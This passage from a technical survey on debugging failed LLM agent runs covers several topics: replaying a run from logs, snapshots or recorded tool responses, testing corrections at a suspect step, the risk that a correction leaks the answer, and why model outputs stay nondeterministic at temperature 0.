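Of the 70 runs behind the 74%, only 28 matched exactly after masking. Another 32 matched only when the order of lines was ignored, and 10 only when the order of characters was ignored too. The runs that replay also aren't a random sample of failures. Of the runs that hit the step limit, 90% replayed, compared with 60% of the longer runs in which the agent submitted a solution.

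Re-execution needs only the log and the initial state, so it works for failures that nobody prepared for. However, it is slow, and it takes longer as the prefix grows. Dong and colleagues measured an average of 14.2 seconds per restoration on SWE-bench tasks, about half of it spent repeating earlier actions. Re-execution also repeats every side effect, so it can't be used if the prefix contains real payments.

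### Feeding recorded results to a restarted system

The second method restarts the agents but not their tools. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace that saves every request to a model or tool during the original run, together with the response and its place in the order of events. To replay the run, SymTrace does the following:

1. It restarts the original agent system with the same task, initial state and configuration.
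2. Whenever an agent calls a model or a tool, it intercepts the call and compares it with the next record. Both the position in the run and the content of the request must match. Luan and colleagues call this boundary matching.
3. If they match, it returns the recorded response without making the call. The agents process the response with their own code, which rebuilds their message histories and internal variables.
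4. If they do not match, it stops and reports the first difference. It does not search further down the log for a record that fits.
5. At the suspect step, it adds the correction to the model's request and sends the request to the real model. From then on, all calls go to real models and tools, which Luan and colleagues call live resume.

In the refund run, the planning agent would open the ticket again and receive the recorded ticket. The research agent would receive the two recorded policies. At step 5, its model would get the original request with a note about the current policy, and everything from the model's response onward would be new.

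This method needs no model calls for the prefix and repeats no side effects. It also restores internal variables that would be hard to save directly. Luan and colleagues applied it to 536 failed runs, and every prefix step it reused passed a check against the record. This was an easy test, because 71% of the runs reused only two or three steps. The recorded failure recurred more often with this method than when they restarted the whole task.

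The agents' own code must behave the same way each time, and the log must contain everything that influenced them. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a similar tool and warn that a step breaks the replay if it reads a clock or a database outside the recorded calls. Replay also depends on how the tool matches each call to a recorded response. Their tool returns the third recorded response to the third call of the same name and raises an error if the number of calls changes, but it can miss a change in their order. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) finds a tool's response by the tool's name and inputs. If an agent looks up the ledger before and after a payment, both lookups have the same name and inputs, so these alone can't determine which response to return. SymTrace's rule separates the two lookups by their position.

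The main weakness is that recorded responses restore what the agents saw without restoring the environment. Suppose the engineer wants to test step 11, the confirmation email, by having the executing agent check the ledger first. SymTrace would return the recorded message that €24 has gone out without making the payment, so the agent would find no record of it in the real ledger.

According to Luan and colleagues, this problem does not arise if the prefix contains no write that the continuation depends on, if someone can reset the environment and safely repeat the write, or if the service has its own checkpoint. A test of step 5 meets the first condition because steps 1 to 4 only read data. Luan and colleagues did not check their 536 runs against these conditions, so some of their continuations may have started from an inconsistent state.

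### Restoring a saved snapshot

A snapshot saves the run's state, so nobody has to reconstruct it. Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox takes a snapshot between actions, while the agent is waiting for the model's answer. It freezes the current files and sends later changes to a new layer on top of them. At the same moment, it makes a frozen copy of the running program. To restore the state, DeltaBox switches back to the old file layer and starts a new program from the frozen copy.

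DeltaBox takes 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore a run, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two systems that restore an entire virtual machine. This speed matters when an engineer needs dozens of continuations from many steps. DeltaBox cannot safely copy open network connections, so a separate program outside the snapshot handles them.

Snapshots have to be taken before anyone knows that the run will fail, so they can't help with a failure that left only a log. Shen and colleagues got around this by re-executing each run once, checking it, and saving the container at every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Later continuations started from the nearest saved container.

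A restoration can also fail without any error message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated world of apps for testing agents, but the program kept using the database it already had in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. After they cleared the memory, all 25 restored copies gave identical results.

### Identical snapshots that did not replay the run

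In their main experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an error that even this comparison misses. They built their own snapshot tool for AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents solve by calling tools. To check a snapshot, they restored five copies and compared their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice two states share a hash only if their data are identical. Every state passed when chance events in the environment were switched off. The check also detected all 45 changes they deliberately made to saved states.

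They then made tool calls fail at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. They replaced the language model with a fixed script that contained the right answers and retried failed calls, so any difference between two continuations had to come from the environment. They tested 24 states, taken from different tasks and different points in a run.

The random failures came from a random-number generator, which produces a fixed stream of numbers from a starting value called a seed. Without a fixed seed, the five copies disagreed with one another in 17 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 22 at the 20% rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp then started each restored copy with the original run's seed. All five copies agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 states at the 5% rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

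The snapshot did not include the position in the random number stream. Suppose a call fails whenever the next number is below 0.20, and the seed produces 0.12, 0.71, 0.55, 0.83, 0.64 and 0.09. The original run made three calls before the snapshot, so its next three calls use 0.83, 0.64 and 0.09, and the last one fails. A restored copy starts the stream from the beginning and uses 0.12, 0.71 and 0.55, so its first call fails. Every other copy also restarts the stream, so the copies agree with one another but all fail on the first call after the snapshot instead of the third.

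The copies resembled the original continuation hardly more than an unrelated sequence of failures would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that independent random numbers would have produced a difference in about 45% and 84% of states. The observed shares were 38% and 83%.

Saving the position of the random stream with the snapshot and restoring it before each continuation fixed the problem. All 24 states then matched the original run at both failure rates. Re-executing the prefix from the start with the original seed worked equally well, because the repeated calls use up the same random numbers.

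The divergence never changed the final result because the script kept retrying until it succeeded, so comparing only outcomes would have shown perfect agreement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does. After a failed call, a model may well switch to another tool instead of retrying.

### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report a replay certificate before they draw causal conclusions from a replay. The certificate is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separately executed reference run when both choose actions by the same fixed rule. The reference can be the original run's continuation or a run rebuilt by re-executing the steps up to the restore point. Comparing restored copies with each other is not enough, because they all lack whatever is missing from the snapshot.

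Comparing the instructions for rebuilding a state is not enough either, because the same instructions can produce different states if a command behaves randomly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the example of TRACE, a dataset whose creators re-execute a recorded prefix and check a hash of the task and the code. Identical hashes show only that two restorations followed the same instructions.

For the refund run, an engineer could restore a copy of the shop to its state just before step 5 and have a script repeat the recorded tool calls from steps 8 to 11. If the results match the log in 19 of 20 restorations, the certificate is 95%. Restorations that crash count as mismatches, because leaving them out would overstate the method's reliability.

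How closely the restored system must match the original depends on the study's causal question. For the counterfactual question, the continuations have to match exactly when both use the same random numbers. For the interventional question, only the rates have to match. For example, the payment service should fail equally often in both systems. The engineer should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

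In the interventional case, each corrected continuation should restart the environment with its own seed, shared only with the uncorrected continuation that serves as its control. If ten continuations all use the same seed, they get the same sequence of tool failures and provide only one sample of the environment's randomness.

Published work rarely includes such a measurement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list eight earlier methods that execute interventions, including DoVer, and find no measured certificate for any of them. Shah comes closest, with a tool designed to report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but gives no figure.

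### What nobody can restore

Outside websites change between the original run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's data service replied normally (HTTP 200) in the original run but returned HTTP 429 (too many requests) during the replay. The prefix was identical, but the continuation failed for a different reason. An engineer who saw only the second failure could wrongly conclude that the correction had no effect.

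Restoring the run also leaves sent emails and payments in place. DeltaBox undoes nothing outside its sandbox, and Dong and colleagues say that reversing a write to a remote database requires the remote service to cooperate. The service could group changes into a transaction that it can cancel, hold back its output until the run is final, or make a compensating change. In the refund run, the shop could reclaim the €24, but the customer would still have read the confirmation email.

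The original language model may no longer be available. Many developers request a hosted model by name. Luan and colleagues used "deepseek-v4-flash", but they warn that this name does not identify a fixed version, and their records contain no version confirmed by the provider. For this reason, *NovaFabric* (2026) calls re-running a prompt a month later "a new experiment".

If the provider has withdrawn the model, recorded responses can still restore the run up to the suspect step, but another model has to continue from there. The replay then measures whether the new agent succeeds from the point the original agent had reached. It no longer shows what the original agent would have done, but it can still be useful if the engineer also runs the uncorrected continuations with the new model. Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, provided someone keeps a copy. Canale and Soulis took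 66% of their test failures from such models, partly to keep the continuations reproducible.

### What a mocked tool does to the conclusion

Engineers often replace a dangerous tool with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared result without doing the real work. The simplest mock returns the response recorded in the log. Shah's demonstrations use only mocked tools and leave real side effects out of scope.

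After a successful correction, the agent may make a call that has no matching response in the log. In the refund run, the executing agent now asks the payment tool for €60, but the recorded request was for €24. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore requires an explicit rule for calls that have no recorded response. This rule can determine the result. If the mock returns an error, the correction appears useless. If it reports success for every request, a payment to the wrong customer also counts as a success.

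Chawla and Koul show how mocks can prevent a test from detecting a fault. They built six small failures, including one in which a refund tool used the order number as the refund amount. When they mocked every call, the faulty and repaired tools produced the same test result because neither tool ran. When they mocked only the first model call and executed the tool, the results differed in all six cases. They wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often such tests would find faults in practice.

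A replay tool can also fail to deliver the correction to the agents. In NovaFabric's experimental counterfactual mode, a substituted model response reaches the re-executed program, but a substituted tool result changes only the saved record. An engineer who corrects a tool result this way would see no effect on the re-run, however important the result was.

A better mock keeps its own state. For example, a simulated payment service can record the €60 refund in a test ledger, where later lookups and the outcome check can find it. The engineer has to reset this ledger before every continuation, or the refund from the first will still be there during the second.

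Even then, the result depends on how the mock behaves. If the corrected run succeeds with a mocked payment service, the agents ordered the right refund, but the real service might not have paid it. In the earlier example, the payment service is up 60% of the time, and the success rates are 0.3 with the original report and 0.6 with the corrected one. A mock that never fails raises these rates to 0.5 and 1, so the correction appears to add 50 percentage points instead of 30.

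## Choosing and applying the correction

After restoring the run to the point just before the suspect step, the engineer must choose a replacement for that step. A badly chosen correction can make an important step look harmless, or make the outcome worse. Canale and Soulis describe a 44-step run in their simulated shop that failed because the agent's email to a customer was incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the run rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Another model raised a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed in all five continuations, although it succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

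### Five operations on a step

Shah defines five operations, which the table applies to the refund run.

| Operation | In the refund run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the step | The research agent writes its report at step 5 again | How much does the outcome depend on chance from this step on? |
| Force an action | The report at step 5 gives 25% | Would a correct report lead to the right refund? |
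| Replace a tool result | The search at step 4 returns only the current policy | Did the old document mislead the research agent? |
| Edit the history | Before step 5, the research agent's history gains a note that the policy has changed | Would this information have prevented the wrong report? |
| Swap the model | A stronger model takes over from step 5 | Would another model have succeeded from here? |

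Different corrections point to different repairs. If the run succeeds when the engineer changes the figure in the research agent's report to 25%, the error in the report contributed to the failure, but the engineer still doesn't know why the agent made it. If the run also succeeds when the search returns only the current policy, the shop can solve the problem by deleting the old document.

Redrawing is easy to automate because nobody has to know the correct action, but it also redraws every later step. In the earlier example, redrawing step 5 leads to success 36% of the time. Redrawing step 1, which contains no mistake, would work about as well, because the research agent then writes a new report too. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where redrawing still measurably changes the outcome. In the refund run, this would probably be step 6, where the planning agent might still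 check the policy. Step 6 is the last chance to rescue the run, but an earlier step introduced the error.

Swapping the model has a similar drawback. A stronger model that takes over from step 5 might also account for the delivery charge, so its success is weak evidence that the report caused the failure. To test the report alone, the engineer can have the stronger model write only step 5 and the original model continue from there, which amounts to forcing an action.

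### Four edits to the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide history edits into four classes by the explanation each one tests. All four change only what the agent sees and leave the environment as it was.

A repaired history replaces an error with the correct content. In the refund run, the planning agent would see a report of 25% and continue from step 6.

A change of source keeps the words but attributes them to someone else. For example, the planning agent could read "late orders earn 10%" in a message from the customer instead of the research agent. If it now opens the policy to check, it probably accepted the original figure because it trusted the research agent. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same claims appeared in a user's message, a tool result or a memory entry instead of the model's own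 reasoning.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of a message's source from the effect of its content. Its agents play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and send each other messages. The paper compares a real message with meaningless text, both labelled as coming from the partner, to test the effect of the content. It also compares the same meaningless text with and without that label to test the effect of the label.

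Inert filler replaces a message with neutral text of the same length. Deleting the message would also shorten the history and remove a turn, and either change could affect the agent. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) therefore compares three versions of the same frozen run, in which a message from another agent is delivered, hidden, or replaced with a neutral message in the same format.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of replacement text matters in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, and found little difference. In 264 conversations, they replaced all the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", written either once or enough times to match the original's word count, though not necessarily its token count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final answers improved by 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one.

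An engineer can also reverse the test by inserting an error into a successful run and checking whether it now fails, for example by changing the report in a successful refund run from 25% to 10%. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which an agent continued from steps copied from a failed run. In two chemistry tasks, identifying a molecule from its spectra and analysing inorganic substances, late steps from a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less.

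### When the correction carries more than the fix

A correction should replace the error and leave everything else to the agents. Consider three possible reports at step 5:

1. "Late orders earn 25%."
2. "Late orders earn 25%, so the refund is €60."
3. "Late orders earn 25%. Remember to include the delivery charge."

Only report 1 corrects the research agent's mistake and nothing else. With it, the run succeeds 60% of the time, and some of the failures happen because the planning agent forgets the delivery charge. Report 2 also includes the planning agent's calculation, and report 3 includes advice for a later step. Either addition would raise the success rate by preventing a second mistake, and the engineer would wrongly credit the whole increase to correcting step 5.

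Leaked information can also make the wrong step look like the cause of the failure, because a correction that contains the answer could fix the run at almost any step before the payment. For example, if the planning agent's request at step 2 were changed to include "the refund should be €60", the run would probably succeed, even though the original request contained no mistake.

The chemistry experiments include a possible example. When the agent continued from early steps of a successful run, it did little better than it did without help, and sometimes did worse. Its success rate jumped only when it received the last steps. Those steps probably contained most of the solution, so the jump doesn't show that an unaided agent goes wrong near the end.

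Leakage is a realistic concern because the person or model writing the correction often knows the answer. AgenTracer, for instance, substitutes an action known to be correct. In DoVer, Ma and colleagues give the task's answer to the model that writes the correction, with an instruction not to reveal it. They do not test a version without the answer.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, used a similar prompt but also tested it without the answer. The share of proposed corrections that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on difficult web-search questions, and from 64.7% to 58.7% on medical questions that also require web searches. It rose by six percentage points on programming tasks and hardly changed on arithmetic.

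Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of an exact test for web-search answers, which makes a good correction harder to find without a reference. But the drop would also appear if the corrections gave away part of the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the web-search comparison covers only 21 failed runs.

### Restricting what the correction can say

Canale and Soulis limit leakage by restricting the form of the correction. A diagnosing model may replace one step with one tool call, such as opening a document or issuing a refund. Before executing the call, their system deletes the free-text fields "reason" and "summary" and shortens the remaining text fields. The tools never repeat free text in their results, so a diagnosing model cannot use these fields to send the agent a plan.

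The best corrections of this kind direct the agent to evidence it missed. In 17 of the 33 failed runs from the benchmark's hardest level, the agent never opened an image it could have consulted. Two of the diagnosing models could not process images, so they could not leak an image's contents to the agent. Their corrections still raised the agent's success rate on this level by 42 and 39 percentage points over uncorrected continuations, compared with an average of 39 points across all models. Often, the correction only had to tell the agent to open the image.

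A tool call can still contain part of the answer, such as the correct amount for a refund. A correction that only makes the agent read something reveals less of the answer, but the agent can then repeat its original mistake. Corrections that redid a faulty action raised the success rate by 46 points, compared with 41 points for corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped. Canale and Soulis caution that the two groups involve different failures.

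This restriction does not fit step 5 of the refund run, which is a message. The engineer could replace the search at step 4 with a call that opens only the current policy, but this would test the search rather than the message at step 5. When the correction has to be text, a common safeguard is to change as little as possible.

Bonagiri and colleagues measure the size of an edit by comparing the original and the corrected step token by token. If $m$ is the number of positions with the same token, $n$ and $n'$ are the two lengths, and $L$ is the larger of them, the score is

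$$\frac{m}{L}\left(1-\frac{|n-n'|}{2L}\right)$$

A score of 1 means no change. If we count each word as a token, changing "late orders earn 10%" to "late orders earn 25%" keeps three of four words in place and scores 0.75. Among the corrections that work, the system chooses the one with the highest score.

The score is too sensitive to word position. "Currently late orders earn 25%" scores 0 because the extra word at the beginning shifts all the others. For web-search tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues recommend edit distance as an alternative, which counts insertions and deletions. The two measures chose the same correction only 58% of the time on those tasks.

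A small edit can leak as much as a large one. Changing "€24" to "€60" at step 7 alters one word but gives the executing agent the final answer. The engineer therefore also needs to check what information the agent that wrote the original step had available. The research agent had the current policy, so it could have reported 25%, but it had no way to predict which mistake the planning agent would make later.

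### A repaired history in a damaged world

A correction at step 5 comes before anyone has paid the customer, so the history and the shop's records still agree. A later correction can make them disagree. Suppose the engineer restores the run to just before step 12 and edits the history so that the report, the calculation and the payment all show the right figures, but the ledger still shows a payment of €24. If the planning agent checks the ledger, it will find that this payment contradicts the edited history. It might then report a fault in the payment service or order a second refund.

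Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a combination off-support, meaning that real runs don't produce it. The agent's behaviour in it can't be used to infer what would have happened if the report had been right from the start.

Leaving the damage in place can still make sense if the engineer wants to know how the agent reacts to it. The engineer could change only the report to 25% and keep the wrong calculation and the €24 payment. This could happen in a real run if the planning agent misread the report. The replay then tests whether seeing the correct percentage would have led the planning agent to notice the underpayment before closing the ticket.

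To measure the full effect of the error, the engineer must resume before the first action that changed the world, or repair the history and the world together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that shows how much the state of the world can matter. Coding agents had to fix several bugs in the same project, one after another. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the project to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they started from the results of their own earlier work.

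### What happens after the correction

Most replay methods let every agent make new decisions after the correction. *Introspecter*, a tool for studying debates between language models, does this after an edit to one agent's intermediate state. This measures the total effect of the correction, including everything the other agents do in response. In the refund run, the corrected report raises the success rate from 30% to 60%, so its total effect is 30 percentage points.

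An engineer can instead keep some of the recorded replies to isolate a narrower effect. If the engineer keeps the planning agent's messages at steps 6 and 7, the executing agent still receives an order to pay €24, and the run fails however good the report is. The report has no effect with these messages fixed because it influences the payment only through the planning agent.

Li and colleagues keep the user's messages fixed in a method they call Turn Surgery. They studied tasks that a simulated user reveals piece by piece, and selected 237 conversations in which a model did worse than when it received the whole task at once. In each conversation, they replaced one of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's recorded messages, and had the model regenerate its later replies. They repeated this for every earlier reply, which gave 1,440 usable results.

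On average across conversations, 31.5% of the replacements improved the final answer, 57.6% made no difference, and 10.8% made it worse. In 76 of the 157 conversations with a pass-or-fail outcome, replacing a single reply turned failure into success. Part of this improvement comes from generating the later replies again. In a smaller test with one model, replacing the reply raised the score by 0.085 compared with a replay that kept the original.

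Recorded replies can make the conversation incoherent. The simulated user wrote each message in response to the assistant's previous one, so after the edit, the user may answer a question the assistant never asked. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results exclude any change in the user's behaviour. This limitation is modest when the user is reading out a fixed list of requirements, but it matters more when two agents negotiate or divide up work.

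Reusing recorded tool results causes a similar problem. *EDGE* (2026) tests whether one error leads to another by correcting the first and keeping all recorded tool results. This isolates the first error's effect through the agent's reasoning. But if the correction improves a search query, the agent still gets the old query's results, and the correction appears to have no effect.

Stopping after the next action avoids these inconsistencies. *SwarmSafe-Delta* scores one action after each version of the message, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* measures the probability of the agent's next move. Neither needs later replies, recorded or new. For the refund run, such a test could show that the planning agent computes €60 after a correct report, but not whether the customer gets the money.

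### DoVer: editing plans and instructions

Ma and colleagues designed DoVer for agent teams that repeatedly plan, act and plan again. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the log wherever the team made a new plan. Each plan and its execution count as one attempt.
2. For each failed attempt, the model names the agent and step that it considers responsible and explains why.
3. The model writes a replacement for the plan or for an instruction to one of the other agents. Its prompt contains the task, the correct answer, the diagnosis, the suspect step and the two steps before it.
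4. DoVer restores the saved state before that step, inserts the replacement and lets the team continue. It does this three times for each correction.

Splitting the log helps because different attempts can fail for different reasons. In one run, the team first looked for a web page by scrolling and later tried a calendar. Each strategy failed differently, so naming a single decisive step for the whole run would be arbitrary.

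DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, even when another agent made the mistake. In the refund run, it would rewrite the request at step 2 rather than the research agent's report, so a successful replay would not show where the mistake was.

A correction can also contain more than one change. In one case, a browsing agent scrolled aimlessly through NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. The correction was an instruction to search the archive directly, restrict the dates to one week, look for "city lights" or "horizon", and report the title, date and a summary. The team then found the right answer. This supports the diagnosis that the search strategy was poor, but it does not show that any one scroll caused the failure.

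The first three rows of the table show results with Magentic-One, and the last row shows results with a team of maths-solving agents built with the AG2 framework. GPT-4o wrote the corrections and powered the agents.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Attempts corrected | Continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 26 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% |
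| Easier GAIA questions | 26 | 63 | 27.5% |
| Maths problems from GSMPlus | 214 | 198 | 49.0% |

The percentages are shares of continuations after a correction, not of failed runs, since one failed run can contain several attempts. They also include any runs that would have succeeded on a second try without a correction.

On the GAIA questions from Who&When, Ma and colleagues also tried asking a model to criticise and revise the final answer, and sending such criticism back to the agents for one more round. Neither approach repaired any of the 26 failures. By the end of a long run, the agents have often moved far from the point where they went wrong.

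The quality of the correction depends on the model that writes it. On the same questions, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 11.3%, or 14.3% when its prompt included three examples of good corrections.

Some failures can't be repaired just by changing a message. One corrected instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only a little. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then repair three runs where it had previously failed.

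### CausalFlow: three proposals for every step

Bonagiri and colleagues' system, which works with single agents, tests every step except the last, without first asking a model to pick a suspect step. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the system tests each one by replacing the step and recomputing the rest of the run. If at least one correction leads to success, the step receives a causal responsibility score of 1, and otherwise 0. The system then keeps the smallest successful correction.

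It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it executed the rest of the run on only one of the four benchmarks. On the other three, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs repaired | How the system tested the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | Predicted |
| Programming (MBPP) | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | Executed |
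| Web search (SealQA Hard) | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | Predicted |
| Medical web search (MedBrowseComp) | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | Predicted |

One passage in the paper's appendix lists arithmetic among the executed tasks, but according to the descriptions of the experiment and its running time, a model predicted the outcome.

Bonagiri and colleagues manually checked 30 repairs from each of the two web-search benchmarks. Excluding unclear cases, they confirmed 91% and 86%, which would lower the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. This check addresses grading errors, but not the lack of an actual rerun.

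Only the programming result is based on execution, and it too has limits. A run consists of reasoning, a generated program and a test of that program. After the program is corrected, only the test remains, so the agent has few decisions left to make. The published counts are also inconsistent, because the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems. A simpler method, in which the model criticised and rewrote its own program, repaired 80.3% of its failures, though with larger changes.

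Requiring only one success in three also lets luck inflate the score when an agent actually continues the run. If the agent recovers in 30% of continuations regardless of what happens at a step, the chance of at least one success in three tries is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. CausalFlow would then identify most harmless steps as causes of the failure.

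## Why two continuations from the same state differ

In the refund run, 30% of the continuations succeed with the wrong report still in place, although they all start from the same restored state. This variation can come from the model's sampling, its arithmetic, the tools, the timing of the agents, and changes to the model itself. Setting the temperature to 0, the usual way to make a model repeatable, removes only the variation from sampling.

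### Sampling and temperature

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the sampler favors tokens to which the model gives a high probability $P(v)$:

$$P_T(v)=\frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w P(w)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the first word of the planning agent's message at step 6 decides what it does next. "Compute" has probability 0.7 and leads to the wrong refund, while "Check" has probability 0.3 and leads the agent to check the current policy. At temperature 1, the agent checks the policy in 30% of continuations. At temperature 0.5, it does so in about 16%, because $0.3^2/(0.3^2+0.7^2)=0.155$. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the agent never checks.

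An engineer can't always choose this setting. Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature at all.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −99.5. The exact answer is 1.3. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100 twice:

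$$((100+0.4)+0.4)-99.5\;\to\;(100+0.4)-99.5\;\to\;100-99.5=0.5$$

If it adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, the second 0.4 survives:

$$(100+0.4)+(0.4-99.5)\;\to\;100-99.1=0.9$$

Suppose this sum is the model's score for "Compute", and "Check" scores 0.7. At temperature 0, the model writes "Check" when the numbers are added in the first order and "Compute" when they are added in the second, without drawing a random number. Real models keep more digits, so the order usually matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But a long run contains thousands of tokens, and one different word can lead to a different tool call.

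The order changes because a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the size of the batch affects a single sum. When the batch is small, the server splits the sum between several processors to keep them all busy, then combines the partial results. When the batch is large, each processor can add up whole sums on its own. The order used for the same request can therefore vary with how many other people are using the server at that moment.

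For text generation, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected a different explanation that many engineers had given, that the order depends on which parallel processor finishes first. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. But when it multiplied only the first row of one matrix instead of all 2,048 rows, the result for that row changed.

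In some models, other users' requests can affect which parts of the model process a token, as well as the rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If the experts have limited capacity, the choice of experts can depend on which other texts the server is processing, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

Replay can change the model's exact calculations even when the message history is restored perfectly. In the original run, the model generated its messages one token at a time and could keep the intermediate results in memory. After a restoration, the server often has to read the whole history again in one pass, which can change the order of the additions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of processing the same text, using the small model Llama3.1-8B on vLLM, a widely used open-source server. The scores for the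 next token were identical to the last bit in only 53 of 384 comparisons. Most such differences are too small to change the chosen token.

### The Feynman experiment

Thinking Machines Lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

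All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This first difference is harmless, but a similar one in an agent's search query could make the search return different documents.

The company then replaced normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. The new versions add in the same order however many requests the server is handling, which makes them *batch-invariant*. With these versions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

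This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code.

### Deterministic modes in 2026

Two open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer such a mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that users switch on with one setting. It supports recent hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and the page lists the models that the developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar option. Both modes also work at temperatures above 0 if the request includes a seed.

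Qin and colleagues tested how well these modes work. The table shows how often the next-token scores matched exactly when the server processed the same text in two ways. All tests used FlashAttention 3, the default attention software for both servers on that GPU.

| Model and server mode | Different batch | Prompt split into chunks | History generated or reread | Start of prompt already in memory |
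|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM standard | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, vLLM batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SGLang deterministic | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, vLLM standard | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B, vLLM batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
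| Gemma3-4B, SGLang deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

Both modes worked perfectly with Llama3.1-8B and failed often with Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models. With different attention software, the results from SGLang's deterministic mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and reread history, even with Llama. An engineer should therefore test the exact combination of model, server and settings before relying on it. The server that Qin and colleagues built matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but they promise identical results only for a fixed hardware and software configuration.

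In tests by Zhao and colleagues, vLLM's batch-invariant mode still generated up to 74% less text per second. One generation step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. Their own system reduced this to 32.6 milliseconds. It processes each new prompt alone and then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so the standard fast software always adds numbers in the same order. This suits a study that runs hundreds of continuations at once, but it wastes most of the computation when only a few are active. They checked for identical output only on answers of at most eight tokens.

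A cheaper option for small studies is to run a model locally and send it one request at a time. Shah found that such a model reproduces a run exactly with a fixed seed, because no other requests share the batch.

Users of hosted models depend on the provider for deterministic output. Providers may be reluctant to offer it because it can slow other requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch ran 56% slower. It describes deterministic operation as largely confined to debugging and verification. *DiFR* adds that real services often mix several kinds of GPU and software, which can change the results even if each machine is deterministic.

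Many hosted services accept a seed, but using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of the four repeated calls reproduced the original answer. All 34 repeated calls to a server they controlled did. Four calls is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed without reporting it. Its responses also lacked the identifier that some providers include to show which server configuration produced an answer.

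### Tools, timing and model updates

Even a deterministic model can give different answers if its tools return different results, such as when a website has changed or a payment service is down. Some tests also include a simulated customer, usually another language model, which adds further sampling and rounding differences.

When several agents work at the same time, the sequence of their messages can vary. Suppose the planning agent asks one agent for the order details and another for the refund policy. If the policy arrives first in one continuation and second in another, the planning agent reads a different history in each and may act differently, even at temperature 0. The replay system of Luan and colleagues checks the sequence of events in the prefix but does not control the agents' scheduling, so the sequence can still change after the suspect step.

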